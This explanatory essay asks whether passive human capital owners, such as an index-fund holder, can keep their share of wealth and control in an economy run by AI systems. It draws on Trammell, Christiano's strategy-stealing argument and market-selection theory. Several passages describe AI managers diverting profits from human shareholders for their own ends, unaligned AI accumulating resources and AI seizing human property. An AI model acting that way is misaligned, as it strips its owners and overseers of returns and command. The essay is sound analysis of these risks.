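# Whether humans can keep a stable share of control by owning capital in an AI economy

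## What it means to own capital, to hold a share and to have control

Suppose that firms run by AI systems produce nearly everything an economy sells, and that a woman with no wage lives on the income from an index fund. The fund holds a small piece of every listed company, in proportion to the company's size, and passes the dividends on to her. She does not choose the companies, deal with the AI systems that run them or take part in what they make. Her payments grow as the companies grow.

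People who study the economics of advanced AI ask whether humanity as a whole could live this way. If machines come to do nearly all productive work, most people could no longer live by selling their labour, but they might still live off what they own and steer the economy as shareholders. Some argue that they could do so indefinitely, because someone who owns a share of a fast-growing economy keeps the same share as it grows, and a constant share of the wealth brings a constant share of control. The woman with the index fund is the typical case. She is a passive owner, someone who holds a broad set of assets and takes no part in running them.

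### Capital and the share of income it earns

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, defines capital as everything productive besides labour. This includes a barber's chair and scissors, data centres, farmland, patents and the firms that hold them. Money is not capital in this sense, although it buys capital.

Income goes either to workers or to the owners of capital. If a bakery has $1 million left after paying for flour and power, and spends $650,000 of that on wages, the other $350,000 goes to the owner, the landlord and the bank, and the bakery's capital share is 35 percent. A country's capital share is the same fraction taken over all its income. Trammell puts it at between 20 and 40 percent in the developed world historically, so a third is a reasonable starting figure.

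The American figure has recently moved away from that starting point. Statisticians usually measure the other part, the labour share, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. In American nonfarm business, it fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent at the start of 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

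The remainder includes taxes on production and the wear of equipment as well as income from capital. It excludes what proprietors earn by their own work, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as labour income and estimates by assuming that they make as much per hour as employees in the same sector. *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, in the Hindustan Times, uses a broader measure that puts pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of all American income and corporate profits before tax at a record 13.2 percent. The rest goes to recipients including unincorporated businesses, landlords and lenders. The article attributes the long decline in labour's share partly to globalisation, very large firms and weaker unions, as well as to technology, so the decline is a poor gauge of how far automation has gone. Labour's share also varies widely between countries. Kıvanç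 (2026), in *Ücretin GSYH'deki payı Türkiye'de %34,5, dünyada %53*, reports International Labour Organization figures of about 53 percent of output worldwide, 71.1 percent in Switzerland and 27.5 percent in Qatar.

### Why full automation would raise the capital share

Whether adding capital raises or lowers its owners' share of income depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Take a delivery company with ten drivers and ten vans. An eleventh van adds almost nothing, because nobody is free to drive it. If every delivery company keeps buying vans anyway, the rent a van can earn falls, and drivers' wages rise as the companies compete to hire them. Vans and drivers are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Now suppose the vans can drive, load and unload themselves. An eleventh van, or a hundredth, then earns about as much as the tenth, as long as there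 are parcels to carry. The vans have become substitutes for drivers, and the income of the business goes to whoever owns the vans.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which records how readily producers switch between two inputs when the relative price of the inputs changes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI capital as an input of its own, derives the rule: more AI capital lowers labour's share of income if σ is above 1, raises it if σ is below 1, and leaves it alone if σ is exactly 1. In the textbook case where σ is constant and owners and workers are each paid what their contribution adds, the rule takes this form:

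capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

K is the quantity of capital, L is the quantity of labour and c is a constant. The table applies the formula to an economy whose capital share starts at one third and whose technology does not change.

| σ | Capital share at the start | Capital per worker doubles | Capital per worker grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 33% | 20% | 0.5% |
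| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 33% | 41% | 83% |

Economists disagree about which row describes the past. Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* prompted Trammell's essay, placed the industrial economies in the bottom row. Trammell sides with the more common view that they belong in the top one. He cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. On this view, the capital share did not collapse as machinery accumulated, though the top row seems to imply that it should have, because most inventions saved labour. They let each worker use more equipment, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers, so the two sides of the ratio grew together.

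Full automation would end that balance. It means that machines can do every productive task, so human labour no longer limits output. Trammell adds that capital must also be abundant, since robots that can do a job change little while there are only a handful of them. People might still work under full automation, and might even earn high wages, but output could keep growing without them.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models wages in such an economy. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are necessary for growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck tasks, while humans may keep some supplementary work. Total output then becomes the sum of what computers and people each contribute. A worker's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work, because no employer would pay more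 than that.

Suppose 100 units of computing power can reproduce everything that humans do, and each unit earns one unit of income. When the economy has 100 units of computing power, humans earn 100 out of a total income of 200, or half. When it has 9,900 units, they still earn 100, but out of 10,000, or 1 percent. Nobody's pay has fallen, but as computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero and capital's share rises towards 100 percent.

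### The amount, the fraction and the command

In that example, wages stay the same in amount but fall towards zero as a share of output. Wages can even rise while labour's share falls. In an illustrative calculation in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, a 10 percent increase in AI capital raises wages by about 0.35 percent and output by about 1.38 percent, so labour's share drops by about 1 percent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) likewise estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering labour's share.

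In the same way, humans can grow richer while the human share, the fraction of all wealth that humans own, shrinks. Suppose the world's wealth totals 100 units today and humans own all of it. Some decades later the total is 20,000 units, of which humans own 10,000 and AI systems own the rest. Human wealth has grown a hundredfold, but the human share has fallen from 100 percent to 50 percent. If the total had instead reached one million units while humans owned the same 10,000, the human share would be 1 percent, and humans would still be a hundred times as rich as they are today.

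People who say that humans would "do well" or "lose out" in an AI economy often mean different things. They may be talking about the amount of wealth humans own or about the fraction of all wealth that humans own. The amount matters for food, medicine, houses and anything else that machines can make in growing numbers, and a hundredfold increase buys a very comfortable life. The fraction matters where supply is fixed and buyers compete. Trammell gives the example of the world's most beautiful beach, whose price the very rich might bid up. An owner with 10,000 units of wealth can outbid an owner with 1,000 but loses to an owner with a million, however good a life the 10,000 would otherwise buy. The fraction also matters at a company meeting, where somebody who holds 1 percent of the voting shares has 1 percent of the votes whether the company is worth a million dollars or a trillion.

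A further quantity, command, is what humans can make the economy do. It includes closing a dangerous factory, moving computing power from advertising to medical research, or dismissing a manager who ignores instructions. Neither the amount nor the fraction determines how much command people have. For example, two populations might each own half of all wealth, but one chooses the directors of every large company while the other receives a quarterly payment and has no say.

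### What one share carries

An ordinary share in a company gives its holder two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights, the first kind, are claims to dividends and to the proceeds of a sale. If a company has issued 1,000 identical shares and pays out $50,000 in dividends this year, the holder of one share receives $50. If someone buys the whole company for $2 million, the same holder receives $2,000.

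The share also carries one vote in a thousand when shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the managers, and it may let the holder sue if the directors break their duties. These are control rights, which are all the powers to vote, replace managers, go to court and decide how assets are used. A single share gives very little of that last power, because its holder cannot directly choose what the computers in the company's data centre run and must act through the vote, the board and the managers.

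Companies can separate the right to dividends from the right to vote. Suppose the founder keeps 100 of the 1,000 shares, and these carry ten votes each while the other 900 carry one vote each. The founder is then entitled to 10 percent of the dividends but casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, a majority. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article on how societies might share out wealth after artificial general intelligence arrives, Trammell and Ho (2026) point to shares with no vote and imagine letting minority shareholders veto certain policy changes. They also caution that control has more than one dimension. A public fund that holds a large block of shares and uses its votes aggressively might, in some respects, give citizens more say over companies than the same shares would if they were divided among millions of owners.

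At one extreme, people could have income from capital and no control rights over it. Trammell describes an economy in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs run competing businesses with it. Private individuals receive cash from time to time, decide what to buy and take part in politics, but make no decisions about production. At the other extreme, owners could command their capital directly, with no board or manager in between. Trammell and Ho imagine equipment fitted with a device that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it.

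The woman with the index fund is much closer to the first extreme. She has a claim to the cash, but the fund is the shareholder, and the company that manages it usually casts the votes. She can sell her holding, move to another fund, or vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies.

### Capital that AI systems hold

In the example with 20,000 units, AI systems held half of all wealth. AI-held capital is capital whose returns AI systems can keep and reinvest for their own ends, whether through legal title or practical command. The term is narrower than "AI capital", which economists use for the chips, software and robots that do the work. A data centre full of AI systems is AI capital, but it is not AI-held if its profits go to human shareholders, who can spend or reinvest them as they please. This is true even if software makes all of the data centre's operating decisions.

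AI systems do not currently own property in law. When an AI system trades shares or pays a supplier, the assets and money belong to a person, a company or another body that the law recognises. AI systems could hold legal title to capital only if the law changed, for instance to let them open accounts in their own names and keep what they earned.

AI systems could control capital in practice without such a change. Humans could own all of a company's shares while its AI managers retained all the profit and spent it on projects of their own choosing, and the shareholders had no working way to stop them or get the money out. The share register would still list only human owners, but the capital would be AI-held, because AI systems would decide where the returns went and the decision would serve their ends. Such capital counts as AI wealth when calculating the human share. Counting only legal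 titles would put the human share at 100 percent for as long as the law kept AI systems from owning anything.

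## The argument that a passive owner's share stays constant

AI systems could own capital without reducing the human share if human wealth grew as fast as theirs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out an early version of the argument that owners could keep pace in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014).

The argument starts from a model that its proponent calls naive. In this model, this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls resources also controls what they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, nobody's share changes. For example, an owner with 1 unit out of 100 has 1.1 out of 110 after a year of 10 percent growth, which is still 1 percent. A person who acquires 1 percent of the world's resources today may therefore own 1 percent of them for a very long time.

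Most owners spend some of their returns, so their wealth grows more slowly than that of owners who spend less. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. One family reinvests the whole return and the other spends half of it. After 50 years the second family has about eleven times its original wealth, but its share of the families' combined wealth has fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent. In Christiano's model, this continues until extremely patient owners hold the great majority of resources, and then shares stop changing.

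The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient household would end up owning all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that this happens within a finite time in an economy with a fixed set of households that differ in patience and cannot borrow. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find that if people with no wealth keep entering the economy, it can settle into a state in which less patient people also keep some capital.

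A woman who lives on the dividends from her index fund can keep her share only if the other owners spend as large a part of their returns as she does.

### Why the model fails today and might hold later

Christiano calls his model "empirically untenable" as a description of the world so far, partly because most output goes to workers. By his figures, someone with 1 percent of the world's capital collects only about 0.3 percent of world output. Suppose the world has 300 units of capital and produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 70. Someone who owns 3 units of capital earns 0.3. If everyone, including workers, saved their whole income, this owner would have 3.3 units out of 400 a year later, and their share would have fallen from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent. If machines did all the work, all 100 units would go to owners of capital. The same owner would then earn 1 unit and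 have 4 out of 400, which is still 1 percent.

His other reasons are that governments tax and redistribute large fortunes, and that owners die and are succeeded by heirs or managers who want somewhat different things. No generation can determine the values of the next. Christiano expects machine intelligence to weaken all these forces. An owner could design a manager with exactly the owner's values and keep copies of it running indefinitely. Machines might also win political representation, and if 1 percent of them shared the owner's values, he sees no reason why politics should work against those values.

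By "control", Christiano means that resources serve a certain set of values, regardless of who legally owns them or votes on their use. In his scenario, machines that share an owner's values may even own the property themselves. His model treats control as part of holding resources, so he does not have to derive it from ownership. His owner therefore differs somewhat from a shareholder, who could own part of a company's wealth without controlling any of it in this sense if the company's AI managers had other values.

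He thinks the conclusion is plausible but "very far from certain". He also warns that influence may shift a great deal during the transition to machine intelligence, perhaps largely to machines with alien values. Under his model, each owner's share after the transition would then stay constant.

### Assets that double with the economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) that once robots do nearly all jobs, the economy might double roughly every month, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now. People would have to live off assets such as stocks, patents and real estate, whose value should double about as fast as the economy. At that pace, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. Doubling would not help someone who began with nothing, and Hanson accepts that people without enough assets, insurance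 or charity could starve.

The claim is stated without proof, but it is reasonable for all assets taken together. Their value depends on the income buyers expect from them, and if capital earns nearly all income, its income grows about as fast as the economy. The claim is much weaker for any single asset. Trammell argues that a cheap house is especially unlikely to gain from automation, because it isn't used to make or run computers and robots.

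An index fund seems to solve this problem because it holds a little of everything. The economist William Sharpe gave the standard reason why its holders need not fear cleverer investors, which is that before costs, the average actively managed dollar earns the same return as the average passively managed one. Index investors hold each asset in proportion to its market value, so they earn the market's return. All the other investors together hold what is left, which has the same composition, so as a group they earn the market's return too, even if every one of them is a superhuman AI trader.

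Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe's equality assumes a market portfolio that never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers change which companies they include, so even passive investors must trade regularly. Better-informed traders may gain at their expense each time. Sharpe's equality also covers only the market that the fund tracks, so it does not apply to firms that never sell shares to the public.

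For most of history, investment returns have exceeded economic growth, so a saver could hope for a larger share of influence over the future than over the present. But Hanson says the saver's growing wealth brings this influence only if the saver can reliably influence how the returns are spent.

### Copying what an unaligned AI does

AI systems might gain wealth in ways other than trading shares, such as founding companies, lobbying or making alliances. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) makes a more general argument that covers these methods too. He supposes that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and that unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human ones, control the other 1 percent. He asks whether humans can expect to end up with 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future.

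The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In the game it describes, each player chooses an action and receives a fraction of a fixed total, and the fractions add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so players who exchanged actions would also exchange payoffs, and nobody has a built-in advantage. The payoffs may depend on some fact about the world that no player knows.

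Suppose the game has 100 equal players, of whom 99 are human and one is an unaligned AI. The humans can reason as follows:

1. Each human player copies the AI's method of choosing. If the AI picks at random among several plans, each human makes a separate random choice with the same odds.
2. All 100 players now choose in the same way, so by symmetry each can expect the same payoff.
3. The payoffs add up to 1, so each player can expect 1 percent, and the 99 humans together can expect 99 percent.

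Taylor proves more generally that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, if it knows the other players' policies. The coalition does not need to know the hidden fact or be unusually well organised. If the AI side had ten of 100 players acting as a team, the humans could form nine teams of ten, and no human team would have to coordinate better than the AI team does.

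Taylor also shows that in some symmetric games a majority can take almost everything, so humans with less than half of the resources could not rely on the theorem. Even a majority's guaranteed share falls in steps as the majority gets smaller. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out games in which a coalition of just under two thirds can get no more than half.

To apply this argument to the real world, Christiano has to assume that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence must be flexible so that humans can decide later what they want. Making money is the easiest strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned AI does and put the money in a different bank account. It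 is harder to copy an AI that favours partners who share its values. Humans can match this only if their own values are at least as common, so a minority cannot copy a majority.

Taylor also argues that the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts, so a plan that suits the owner of a port may be useless to the owner of a farm. Humans would have to adapt the AI's plan to their own position, and Taylor does not know how they could do this in general.

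Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to be a sensible starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which concern ownership. He thinks the most important of the eleven is that people may learn to build capable AI systems without learning to align them. Humans would then have no aligned system to carry out the copied strategy for them.

Institutions could also come to pursue goals of their own. This worries Christiano less, because a company uses most of its influence to earn wages for its employees and dividends for its shareholders. Full automation would remove the employees, leaving only the shareholders to hold the company to its purpose. He also considers the possibility that AI systems with easily stated goals might combine into one very efficient bloc, while humans fail to form 99 others to match it.

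Finally, humans care about more than their influence over the distant future. If AI systems owned 1 percent of all resources and devoted all of it to that future, while humans devoted only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI systems might end up with about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, which the majority might recover by taxing savers.

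In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that defers to its owner's short-term wishes will repeat the owner's mistakes. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as making money for the owner while keeping the owner in control of the company and its profits. An owner with such an AI has a capable and loyal agent competing for her, so she is not passive in any important sense. The woman with the index fund has no such agent and depends on the managers of the companies in her fund, who may not be loyal to her.

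### The five premises

For a passive owner to keep both her share of wealth and her share of control, five premises must hold:

1. Equal growth: human wealth compounds as fast as other wealth. It earns the same return, and its owners reinvest as large a part of that return.
2. Access: humans can buy into whatever grows, including firms that do not exist yet.
3. Title: governments, courts and AI systems continue to respect human claims to property.
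4. Payment: managers pass the returns on to the owners, or reinvest them for the owners' benefit.
5. Command: ownership decides what capital is for, so that managers use it as the owners direct.

Trammell gives comparable conditions for inequality among humans. If everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved at the same rate and earned the same interest, inequality after full automation would settle at some high level. Otherwise, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who save the most and invest for the longest run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replied that Trammell's essay also assumes, among other things, that humans remain the main holders of capital, that property claims hold at any scale and that people stay in control of their own decisions. He agrees that the conclusion follows from these assumptions but does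 not accept them. He expects that AI systems would end up with all the capital if the law allowed them to own any, because they would earn the best returns.

Whenever established owners lose ground to newcomers, they would seem to lack access to some of the investments that newcomers profit from. In his 2014 essay, Christiano responds that if lucky outsiders keep gaining at the expense of existing owners, being a lucky outsider is itself valuable. He argues that once the outsiders are machines, they are another kind of capital, so a shrewd owner with 1 percent of everything will own 1 percent of them too. This works only if someone is willing to sell stakes in those machines, and a passive owner might not know which ones to buy.

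Now let H stand for human wealth, A for all other wealth and G for the factor by which the economy grows. Under equal growth, H becomes H × G and A becomes A × G. Access ensures that no further wealth springs up beyond the reach of human buyers. Title and payment ensure that humans really have H × G, and not merely an entry in a register. The human share at the end is then:

(H × G) ÷ (H × G + A × G) = H ÷ (H + A)

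This is the share that humans had at the start. The growth factor G cancels out, so the share stays the same whether the economy grows twofold or a billionfold, which makes the argument attractive to people who expect very fast growth. But the calculation contains no term for what the capital does, so it implies nothing about control without a separate premise that owners command their capital.

### Ninety percent of an economy that grows a thousandfold

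Suppose humans own 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth and AI systems own the other 10. The economy then grows a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, or 150 years at today's pace and ten months at the pace Hanson imagines. If all five premises hold, humans end up with 90,000 units and AI systems with 10,000. AI systems would then own a hundred times the world's original wealth, but still 10 percent of the total.

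The table shows what happens when a single premise fails. The size of each failure is arbitrary.

| What fails | Human wealth at the end | Human share of wealth | Share of capital that humans direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Equal growth | 9,000 | 9% | 9% |
| Access | 900 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Title | 45,000 | 45% | 45% |
| Payment | about 5,200 | 5% | 5% |
| Command | 90,000 | 90% | 0% |

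In the equal growth row, humans earn less on their assets or spend more of what they earn, so their wealth grows a hundredfold while AI-held wealth grows much faster. In the access row, every existing holding, human or AI, grows tenfold. The rest of the growth comes from new AI-held firms that sell no shares to humans. Humans end up ten times as rich but own less than 1 percent of the economy.

The title row assumes that nothing goes wrong until the end, when a government or a group of AI systems seizes half of what humans own. In the payment row, AI managers keep half of the gain from each doubling and reinvest it for their own ends. Humans' capital then grows by half each round instead of doubling, so 90 units become about 5,200 after ten rounds. AIs would then hold most of the capital still registered to humans.

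The last column treats control as proportional to wealth, but control through voting depends on holding a majority. Humans who voted together would win every election of directors with 90 percent of the votes in every company, or with 51 percent, but with 45 percent they might lose them all. The seizure in the title row could therefore take half of humans' wealth and nearly all of their control. Humans might also remain in charge while owning only 9 percent of the economy, if their shares carried extra votes or the law reserved certain decisions for people.

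When only command fails, humans own 90,000 units and receive the full returns, but the managers decide what the capital does. The owners would still have some influence as customers, because companies that want human money must make things that humans will buy. But if AI systems reinvest all of their returns, human owners can keep their share constant only by reinvesting all of theirs in companies they cannot direct, which leaves them nothing to spend and therefore no influence as customers.

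## What happens to the human share when AI-held wealth grows faster

Suppose AI systems already hold 1 percent of all wealth, by legal title or in practice, and humans hold the rest. Suppose also that nobody seizes anything, every company sells shares to anyone who wants them, and managers pay owners in full. The human share then depends only on how fast each group's holdings grow.

Let H and A be human and AI-held wealth at the start, and let gH and gA be their yearly growth rates, compounding continuously. After t years, human wealth has grown by a factor of e^(gH × t) and AI-held wealth by a factor of e^(gA × t). Dividing one by the other gives the new ratio between them:

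human wealth ÷ AI-held wealth = (H ÷ A) × e^((gH − gA) × t)

Human-held wealth starts at 99 times AI-held wealth. If AI-held wealth grows faster, the two become equal after about 4.6 years divided by the gap between their annual growth rates, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 99. That is about 230 years with a gap of 2 percentage points (0.02) and about 46 years with a gap of 10 points (0.10).

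| Gap in yearly growth | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Years until humans own half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 98.7% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 919 |
| 2 points | 97.3% | 93.1% | 64.5% | 230 |
| 10 points | 40% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 46 |

The decline starts slowly. If AI-held wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than human-held wealth, the human share of the world's wealth falls by about 6 percentage points in the first century and about 29 in the second, so it would be hard to foresee the later losses from the early figures.

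The overall speed of growth cancels out of the formula, but a faster economy would probably have a wider gap between the growth rates of AI-held and human wealth. Suppose AI-held wealth always grows at 1.1 times the human rate. The human share then falls to half after human wealth has doubled about 66 times, which takes roughly 1,000 years if it doubles every fifteen years, as it does now, and five and a half years if it doubles every month, as Hanson imagines. Human wealth would by then be about 10^20 times its starting size, so growth might run into physical limits first.

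### Where a gap could come from

Trammell gives four conditions for stable inequality among humans: equal tax rates, no sudden losses, equal saving and equal returns. These conditions would also keep the ratio of human-held to AI-held wealth constant.

Taxes affect the ratio if they fall more heavily on human or AI-held wealth. If a government taxes human wealth at 1 percent a year, spends the money and cannot tax AI-held capital, it adds one percentage point to the gap in growth rates. If it gives the money to other people who save it, the tax does not change the human share. A yearly tax of 2 percent on AI-held wealth would cancel a gap of 2 points.

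A single sudden loss can have a lasting effect on the human share. If humans lost half their wealth in a crash or a war that spared AI-held capital, the ratio of human to AI-held wealth would fall by as much as it would in 35 years if AI-held wealth grew 2 percentage points faster per year. Trammell expects such losses to matter more after automation. In the past, when an heir squandered a family fortune, the heir's children could work and save. He argues that when nearly all income comes from capital, the family can essentially never recover. He adds that AI systems may be able to commit to a policy much more easily than people can, although people can already set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending the capital quickly.

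Trammell expects the other two conditions to fail even among humans, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Piketty found, for example, that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Trammell attributes this general pattern to fixed costs and access to private firms.

Zvi predicts that AI systems would end up with all the capital, even if everyone respects human property. He relies on the same point about returns, arguing that the best ones would go to the AI systems that someone has directly or indirectly instructed to seek them. In the formula, any permanent gap in returns, however small, eventually gives AI systems nearly everything. His conclusion therefore depends on whether a gap would persist, and the size of the gap determines whether humans have decades or millennia.

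### How much an owner loses by spending

The most obvious reason to expect a gap is that people have to live on their wealth and AI systems might not. Consider an owner who starts with wealth of 1, earns a return of r and spends a fixed amount C each year. Her wealth W changes at this rate:

W′ = rW − C

The solution is W = C/r + (1 − C/r) × e^(rt). A holder who also starts with 1 and spends nothing has e^(rt). Over time, the owner's wealth approaches a fraction 1 − C/r of the other holder's.

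Suppose she spends 3 percent of her starting wealth each year, so C is 0.03. C/r is the value today of all her future spending, and it shrinks as the return rises. At a return of 5 percent, C/r is 0.6, so she keeps 40 percent of her original position relative to the holder who spends nothing. At a return of 30 percent, C/r is 0.1, so she could cover all her future spending by setting aside a tenth of her wealth now, and she keeps 90 percent of her position.

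She could even raise her spending a good deal. If she starts by spending 0.03 of her wealth a year and increases that amount by 20 percent a year while her wealth earns 30 percent, the present value of all her future spending is 0.03 ÷ (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.3 of her starting wealth. She still keeps 70 percent of her relative position, and after 20 years she would be spending about 55 times as much as at the start.

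The result changes if her spending grows at the same rate as her wealth. The table shows how much of her relative position remains after 50 years under three spending rules. All three start with the same spending when the return is 5 percent.

| What the owner spends each year | Return of 5% | Return of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed 0.03 | 45% | 90% |
| 3 percent of her current wealth | 22% | 22% |
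| 60 percent of her returns | 22% | 0.01% |

Fast growth protects the owner in the first row, makes no difference in the second and ruins her relative position in the third. If the woman with the index fund spends her whole return, she does worse still. Her wealth stays the same, and at a return of 30 percent her relative position halves every two years and four months.

Evidence on human saving habits gives some support to the first row. Trammell cites studies finding that people with higher incomes save a larger share of their income, and notes that this holds all the way up the income distribution. One person can spend only so much on food and medicine. But people competing for scarce things, such as the best beaches, may spend more as their rivals grow richer, and population growth would add more people to support.

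Legal spending rules usually follow the second row. American foundations must pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year, a minimum that Trammell expects to become "close to meaningless" once returns are many times higher. A foundation that earned 30 percent would still grow quickly, but its growth rate would be five percentage points lower than that of a holder that earned the same return and paid out nothing. With the same gap between human and AI wealth growth, humans would go from 99 percent of all wealth to half in 92 years. Trammell also suggests minimum spending rules to stop the thriftiest people from outgrowing everyone else. Zvi objects that what counts as spending would be hard to define, and that such a rule would probably cause enormous waste.

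### What matching the savers would cost

If saving decides who holds the wealth, people who see this coming may start to save more before the machines arrive. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this race. Households in the model do not know when transformative AI will arrive. When it does, AI labour replaces all human labour, and each household receives an amount of AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment relative to everyone else's:

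household's AI labour ∝ (household's capital ÷ average capital)^λ

The exponent λ sets how strongly the amount a household receives depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household receives the same amount. If it is 1, a household that is twice as rich receives twice as much, and if it is 2, four times as much. The total is fixed, so one household can receive more only if others receive less.

Every household therefore has a reason to save more than the others. With λ at 1, households initially save about 80 percent of the economy's output. Lenders also demand higher interest, because owning capital brings a claim to future AI labour and making a loan does not. The interest rate on a one-year loan starts at about 10 percent when Maresca uses arrival dates based on the forecasts of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and at about 16 percent when he uses dates from the forecasting platform Metaculus.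 With λ at 0, it starts at about 3 percent in both cases.

All this saving changes nobody's share. The households start with equal wealth and hold the same beliefs, so they all save the same amount, and each receives the AI labour it would have received if none had competed for a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma because everyone would be better off if they could all agree to save less.

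Shares stay equal in the model because its households are identical. It does not include AIs that own wealth, so it cannot show that humans would keep pace with them. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less. He also notes that the forecasters probably differ greatly from the average household, which may expect life to go on much as before. If only some people saved more, the others would enter the AI economy with a smaller share.

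When λ is 0, households save less than usual because they expect to be much richer later. For the first 5 to 12 years, they spend more than the economy produces. People who expect a boom but overlook the competition for shares might do the same, and lose share to any holder that keeps saving.

### Whether better investors end up with everything

Even if humans saved as much as AI systems, the AI systems might invest better. Economists have studied whether markets move wealth towards the people who predict best, a process they call market selection. A betting pool is a simple example.

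In each round, everyone bets all their wealth on a coin toss, split between heads and tails, and those who bet on the winning side share the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on that side. The coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. AI systems use the correct odds and put 60 percent of their wealth on heads and 40 percent on tails, while humans believe the coin is fair and put 50 percent on each. Heads multiplies AI-held wealth relative to human wealth by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Over many rounds, AI-held wealth grows relative to human wealth by an average of about 2 percent a round, so humans who start with 99 percent of the wealth can expect to fall to half after about 228 rounds.

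How long humans take to fall to half depends heavily on the size of their mistake. If they put 58 percent on heads, it would take more than 5,500 rounds.

Dividing the stake according to the true odds is an example of the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews what economists have proved about the rule. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that an investor who follows it, and saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else, eventually owns everything. If nobody follows the rule, the best forecasters may lose to people who predict less well.

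That early model fixed in advance how much each investor saved. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) let investors choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately prosper most. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to a broad class of economies, in which patience and beliefs alone determine who survives.

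Saving more can therefore make up for poor forecasts. If humans in the betting pool saved 98 percent of their wealth each round and AI systems saved 96 percent, the difference would be just enough to offset the humans' mistake about the coin.

These theorems seem to support Zvi, but they rest on assumptions that an AI economy might not meet. One is that markets are complete, meaning people can trade a claim on every possible future event. Blume and Easley found that careful investors can lose to foolish ones in incomplete markets. If optimists push the price of an asset too high, careful investors may rationally consume more now and save less, which can eventually leave the optimists with all the wealth.

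The 2006 result also assumes that the economy's output stays within fixed limits, so it does not directly cover an economy that grows a thousandfold. Blume and Easley later showed that meeting the result's conditions for survival does not guarantee survival.

The theorems also allow a passive owner to keep her share. The humans in the betting pool lose because they act on a wrong belief. If one of them has no opinion about the coin and divides her money between heads and tails in the same proportion as the whole pool, she gets back what she put in whichever side wins, and her share never changes. Blume and Easley describe a theorem by Amir and colleagues with the same exception. An investor who divides wealth according to the assets' expected relative payoffs drives out all the others, unless one of them ends up holding the market portfolio.

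An index fund is the practical version of that strategy, provided its holder saves as much as other owners and the fund holds the whole market. Better-informed investors also have to pay for their information. Blume and Easley report a model by Sciubba in which informed traders buy their information and uninformed traders do not vanish.

Investors can also fall behind through caution. Suppose they can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Staking 20 percent of their wealth on heads each round, as the Kelly rule prescribes, makes it grow by about 2 percent a round in the long run. Staking 10 percent makes it grow by about 1.5 percent, and staking half shrinks it by more than 3 percent, even though every bet is favourable. Trammell points out that if everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, those who roughly follow the Kelly rule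 will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

A person with only one fortune and a family to support may sensibly stake 10 percent of their wealth each round, while an AI system that cares only about long-run growth would stake 20 percent. The AI's wealth would then grow half a percentage point faster per round, and the human share would fall from 99 percent to half in about 900 rounds. In the complete, bounded markets that Blume and Easley studied, attitudes to risk don't affect which investors survive, but those investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy.

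### Owners that want only growth

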